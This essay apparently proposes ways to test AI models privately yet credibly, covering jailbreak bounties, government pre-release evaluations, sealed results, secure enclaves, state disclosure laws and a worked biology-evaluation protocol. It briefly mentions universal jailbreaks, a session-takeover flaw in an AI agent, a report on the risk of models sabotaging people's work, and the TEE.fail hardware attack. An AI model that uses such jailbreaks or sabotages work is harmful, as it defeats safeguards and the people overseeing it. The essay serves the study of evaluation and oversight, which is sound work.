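*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) partly blames the confusion on NIST, which sets the civilian standards. By Soghoian's account, NIST's short statement of December 3 (NIST, 2026) expresses confidence in the post-quantum standards but names no affected algorithm and doesn't seem to address the private discoveries. Soghoian understands that the experts who know more have promised to keep quiet, and fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline. People without clearance also can't tell whether NSA knew about the weaknesses and had kept them secret to exploit them.

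The agencies could have named the affected algorithms, given a rough estimate of their remaining security, and let a group like CIRG examine the evidence and publish an opinion. If Valsorda guessed correctly, naming the curves would have told attackers little. Otherwise, naming the affected algorithms would have stopped people from replacing the wrong systems first. If two companies could find weaknesses separately, others may soon do the same.

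### Six ways to test an AI model in private

AI developers and governments already use some arrangements of this kind, and others are still experimental.

| Arrangement | Whom outsiders have to trust | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation-only bounty | The developer, who picks the attackers and judges the results | The attacks, and often the number of people who tried |
| Government testing before release | The agency, and the developer that gives it access | Most details of dangerous results |
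| Outside review of the full report | The reviewers' skill and independence | The evidence behind the opinion |
| Public stand-in task | Whoever vouches that the stand-in resembles the real task | Direct evidence about the dangerous task |
| Sealed result, published later | Whoever keeps the file | The chance to correct mistakes early |
| Secure computing environment | The chip maker and the authors of the software | The model's answers |

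In an invitation-only bounty, a developer pays selected people to attack a model and requires them to keep quiet. Anthropic ran one in May 2025 through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of filters it had not yet released. The confidentiality agreement for OpenAI's biology bounty that July covered prompts, answers and findings. Such agreements prevent effective jailbreaks from spreading, but they also leave the developer's account as the only public one. If nobody wins, outsiders can't tell how many people took part, how skilled they were or how hard they tried. A better agreement would keep the jailbreak secret but let entrants say how long they worked, whether they succeeded and whether the developer's account is accurate.

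Government testers can combine access to an unreleased model with classified knowledge. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute that later became CAISI access to major new models before release. That December, the institute and its UK counterpart published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45% of 40 cybersecurity exercises, while the best of the other models tested solved 35%. The exercises were public, so others could repeat this part of the test once OpenAI released o1.

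Private testing can also get flaws fixed quickly. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent in 2025 that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But the institutes depend on developers' cooperation and decide what to publish. In May 2024, the UK institute reported results for five models under color names such as Red and Purple, so customers couldn't tell which products it had tested.

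Outside reviewers can read a report that the public sees only in part, then publish their opinion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in October 2025 for Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but not with every argument for that conclusion. Such an opinion is more believable if the reviewers were free to publish an unfavorable one. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its August 2025 report on GPT-5.

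Organizers can publish everything about a test if it uses a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST's ARIA pilot enrolled 457 people in the fall of 2024 to attack three language models. One task was to get a film and television assistant to reveal spoilers. Spoilers are a harmless example of information a system should withhold, but a filter that blocks them may still let through instructions for making a pathogen. Organizers can investigate this by having a few vetted teams attack both a spoiler filter and a dangerous-topic filter. If every team needs about ten times as long to defeat the dangerous-topic filter, the public task is useful for comparing filters, but the hours needed to defeat the spoiler filter would understate the protection against dangerous requests.

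Organizers can also seal a result and publish it later. They write the result in a file, add a long random string and publish the file's fingerprint. When they release the file, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody has changed it. Without the random string, someone could guess the result early by calculating the fingerprints of "threshold crossed" and "threshold not crossed" and seeing which one matched.

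The organizers have to specify exactly what they are fingerprinting. Google published new fingerprints with the second version of its paper, although the circuits were the same, because it was now fingerprinting the original file instead of the program's internal copy. A fingerprint also doesn't show that a result is true or that the organizers will ever release it. They could fingerprint ten results and release only the best one. To prevent this, they should register each test publicly before it starts and give a copy of the file to someone who will publish it on the agreed date.

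A secure computing environment lets a tester score a model without getting its weights, and without showing the developer the questions, which the developer could train on. The two sides first agree on a program that puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and outputs only the score. Both then load their files in encrypted form onto a computer whose processor encrypts its own memory. The processor signs a fingerprint of the program it is running, and each side releases its decryption key only after checking that fingerprint. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute, using public biology questions and GPT-2, an old public model.

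Both sides have to trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that extracted secret keys from processors designed to keep data private, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access, so the computer should be in a building that neither side controls. The parties should also let a few trusted reviewers read a sample of the answers, because otherwise nobody could notice if the scoring program marked good ones wrong.

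### A study that stayed unpublished

In October 2024, 30 of the highest scorers from the ARIA pilot met at CAMLIS, a security conference, to attack AI products from four companies. They also tested whether red-teamers could use a NIST document that lists the risks of generative AI. Wired reported in August 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that some of NIST's risk categories had proved too vague to be useful. NIST had not published the report on the exercise. Wired's sources said the agency had held back several AI documents for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

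A year after the exercise, Kennedy and colleagues published a short paper on how it worked. They refer to the agency only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" and don't list the attacks.

The targets included office software, and nobody has suggested that the findings would help someone build a weapon. The companies had volunteered, so the organizers could have agreed on a publication date with them before the test began. They could also have given a copy of the report to a university, with instructions to publish it on that date unless a named security reviewer objected in writing. Without such an arrangement, the agency could withhold the report without having to explain why.

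### Federal access and state publication rules

The US government gained more access to unreleased models in 2026, but the public learned little about how it uses that access. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

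The rules for using test results can usually be public, even if some of the results should stay secret. The government could publish who runs the tests, what kinds of result can delay a release, how a developer can appeal and how many models it has tested, without revealing any dangerous answers. Without the rules, a developer can't prepare for the test, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

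State laws instead require developers to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

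SB 53 also lets a developer remove material from what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the complete version for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the published one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a financial technology news site. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

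These laws make it harder for a developer to stay silent, but the public still gets the developer's own account of its tests. The federal testers may have used the same model, so they could check that account and state whether it contradicts anything they found, without publishing their own results.

### A worked procedure for one biology evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model, with the safeguards removed, gives better laboratory advice about a dangerous virus than a specialist does. An independent laboratory runs the test, and a university keeps the sealed files. Three reviewers may read everything: a virologist, a statistician and someone nominated by an organization that has criticized the developer. The figures below are invented.

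| Step | Published | Sealed | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Register the test | The threshold, scoring rules, number of attempts and publication date | Nothing | Anyone |
| 2. Write the questions | 40 harmless questions, and a fingerprint of each of 120 dangerous ones | The dangerous questions and their answer key | Anyone for the harmless questions, the reviewers for the rest |
| 3. Fix the model version | A fingerprint of the weights | The weights | The laboratory, which confirms that it loaded the matching file |
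| 4. Run the test | The software, its settings and the model's harmless answers | The dangerous answers | Anyone can repeat the harmless part after release, and the reviewers can read the rest |
| 5. Grade the answers | A scoring guide with harmless examples, and how often the graders agreed | The graded answers | A second pair of specialists, using a random sample |
| 6. Review the evidence | The reviewers' signed opinions, including whether the withheld material would change a reader's conclusion | The full report | Anyone can compare the opinions with the registered plan |
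| 7. Announce the result | The overall score, its margin of error and the hours spent | The scores for each laboratory step | The reviewers |
| 8. Open the files after two years | Questions that are no longer dangerous, and the reason for keeping any others | Questions that are still dangerous | Anyone can compare the released questions with their fingerprints |

In step 1, the developer has to say what it will do with an uncertain result. Specialists average 50% on the dangerous questions, and the developer promises to treat the threshold as crossed unless the model's whole 95% margin of error is below 50%. The model then answers 66 of the 120 questions correctly, or 55%, with a margin from about 46% to 64%, so the developer must treat the threshold as crossed. It would have had to do the same with a score of 45%, because the margin would have reached 54%. This rule gives the developer a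 reason to pay for a larger test.

In step 2, each dangerous question gets its own fingerprint and random string. The university can then publish 80 questions after two years and keep 40 sealed, and anyone can check that the 80 are the originals. With a single fingerprint for the whole file, they could check this only if the university released every question.

The harmless questions in step 4 help outsiders judge whether the developer submitted the same model it later sold. If the tested copy answered 30 of the 40 correctly and the public version answers only 12, the developer has to explain the difference. The developer's filters may be blocking legitimate questions, or it may have released a different model.

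In step 5, the laboratory must not choose which answers the second pair of specialists sees. The organizers can announce beforehand that a particular public lottery draw will determine the sample. If the first graders misgraded 12 of the 120 answers, a random sample of 30 has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them.

The developer may correct factual errors before step 6 and may ask the reviewers to remove hazardous details, but it can't change or delay their opinions. If the three reviewers disagree, each publishes a separate opinion. A reviewer who thinks the developer is using safety as an excuse to hide something embarrassing can say so publicly without describing the material.

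If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer should announce the result the same day it restricts access, because customers who lose access to biology features will guess the reason, much as Valsorda tried to work out a secret from NSA's advice. If the restriction has to come before the registered publication date, the developer should publish the overall result early too.
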